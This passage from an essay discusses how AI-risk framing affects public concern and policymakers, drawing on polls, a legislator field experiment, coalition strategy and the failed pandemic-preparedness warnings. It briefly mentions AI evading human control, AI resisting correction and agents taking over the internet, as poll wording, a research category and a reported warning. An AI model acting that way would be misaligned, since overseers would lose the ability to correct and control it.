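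In an October 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say the resignation drew orders of magnitude more attention than the summer's agent attacks. They reason that hacks are in the news every day and the attacks had caused no known harm to ordinary people, whereas extinction is a visceral threat. But they also point out that the safety community was eager to talk to journalists, and that the public had learned that many AI executives thought disaster fairly likely and kept building anyway. Coxon's wording therefore can't explain all of the attention.

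The essay also distinguishes concern from salience, meaning how high people rank an issue against others. Many Americans express concern about AI when a pollster asks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters polled in 2023 agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. But in Gallup polls, only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue. Politicians can safely ignore a view that most voters hold if hardly any of them base their vote on it.

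Voters seem to support AI regulation even when it isn't described in terms of national security. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters that asked about federal oversight of AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for national security testing. Respondents preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, even though the question explicitly mentioned AI evading human control. The poll comes from an institute that favours regulation, and it can't isolate the effect of any term because its questions varied both the policies and the wording. It does suggest that voters can support regulation when loss of control is mentioned.

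### Which warnings policymakers respond to

The strongest evidence on policymakers comes from a field experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Working with an AI think tank, Schiff and Schiff emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the control emails described the think tank. The emails also presented AI as either an ethical issue or a matter of technological competition. They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on links or signed up for and attended a webinar.

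Stories increased engagement by 34% compared with the control emails, and expert information increased it by 28%, a difference too small to show that stories worked better. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, about 134 per 1,000 would have responded to stories and 128 to expert information. Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and economic versions. Schiff and Schiff (2024) later suggested in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* that stories help legislators learn about an issue quickly.

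The experiment is convincing because it measured what real offices did, not what people said they would do. But opening a link takes much less commitment than voting for a bill. The experiment also didn't compare the language of AI safety with that of security, medicine or consumer protection, so it is better evidence for telling stories than for using familiar terms. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more responsive, so the effect may shrink as legislators learn more.

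Some officials already accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. In a 2026 survey of national security experts, a majority thought the risk of one was at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). In the same survey, 70% said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons (Institute for Security and Technology, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The survey had only 111 respondents and the Future of Life Institute funded it, so it may not represent officials in general. But it suggests that security officials may need less persuading about catastrophe than advocates expect.

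*Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, found that the reports treat AI as unavoidable and its dangers as fixable through regulation, and that they describe harms to individuals more than harms to society as a whole. Gradual loss of human influence is hard to express in these terms, which fits the claim that vocabulary affects which risks get attention. But officials' priorities could also affect their vocabulary, since those who already care most about individual harms would choose words suited to describing them.

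### A broad or narrow safety movement

The choice of words also affects who joins a campaign. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that a focus on extinction may shut out researchers who work on AI safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field covers, and lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how broad AI safety research is. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as corrupted images that a model might misread, and the least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes an AI system resisting correction. They conclude that much of AI safety continues older work on making technology reliable and secure.

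The review shows that many people work on AI safety without focusing on extinction. However, its search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most unpublished papers, where researchers often discuss catastrophic risks. One of its search terms was "robust", which made papers about noisy data more likely to appear. The review didn't test whether talk of extinction had driven anyone away, which would require asking researchers who had left the field or avoided it.

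Narayanan and Kapoor's October essay gives another reason to look beyond extinction. They agree with the safety community that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, and they take seriously Amodei's warning that agents could take over the internet. However, they consider extinction warnings sincere but mistaken, and "counterproductive to AI safety". They also object to treating biological risk as an AI safety problem for alignment to solve. Their own concerns include pandemics, cascading internet failures and the slow decline of journalism. None of these requires superintelligence, so a movement based on them could include people who disagree about it.

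Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that AI safety has traditionally excluded the public, and that its advocates may have to give up some control of their message to gain wider support. A reader quoted by Transformer warns that making extinction one part of a left-wing "omnicause" would alienate the populist right. The reader would instead describe the danger to conservatives in terms of their own priorities, which is also a form of translation.

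A broad coalition could also bargain away the demand that is hardest to win. Suppose parents, trade unions and safety researchers support a bill that requires age checks for chatbots, retraining for displaced workers and independent inspections of AI laboratories. The industry offers to accept the age checks and retraining if the sponsors drop the inspections. Most of the coalition would have what it wanted, and the researchers would have little leverage left.

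Narrow campaigns also have to compromise. California's SB 53 kept SB 1047's focus on catastrophe but dropped its duty of care. Leicht criticises Washington's AI safety lobby for relying on a handful of organisations with similar tactics, and warns that spending too much money narrowly and visibly will provoke opposition. A coalition is probably best built around a measure that several members need for different reasons. For example, incident reports can help both a parent whose child was harmed by a chatbot and a researcher studying loss of control, so neither would readily trade them away.

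### The pandemic warnings

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also gives a strong counter-example to the idea that familiar terms get governments to act. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. Officials already understood the terms, and health ministries existed to act on the warning.

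The spending was also easy to justify. At $2 a person for the world's 7.7 billion people, it would have cost about $15 billion a year, while losing 5% of the world economy to a pandemic would have cost more than $4 trillion. Even without counting deaths, preparation would have paid for itself if it had cut the annual chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point.

At least 11 high-level panels and commissions have made recommendations on pandemic preparedness since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, but governments never implemented most of them. Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money needed. Narayanan and Kapoor think the root cause is that voters reward politicians for spending on relief but not on preparedness.

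This is good evidence that familiar terms and a modest price aren't enough. They may still make a difference, because nobody knows how governments would have responded to a less familiar warning. Governments have also acted after warnings in ordinary health terms. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer, governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Scientists had warned of more skin cancer, but it also helped that few companies made the chemicals and that substitutes were within reach.

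Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for resilience face the same obstacle, since they also depend on spending money before a disaster. The problem may be worse in cybersecurity, where they say there is no culture of modelling catastrophic risks. Markets don't fill the gap either. The insurance market Lloyd's of London excludes severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Describing an AI catastrophe as a cybersecurity problem would therefore assign it to a field that has barely planned for its own catastrophes.
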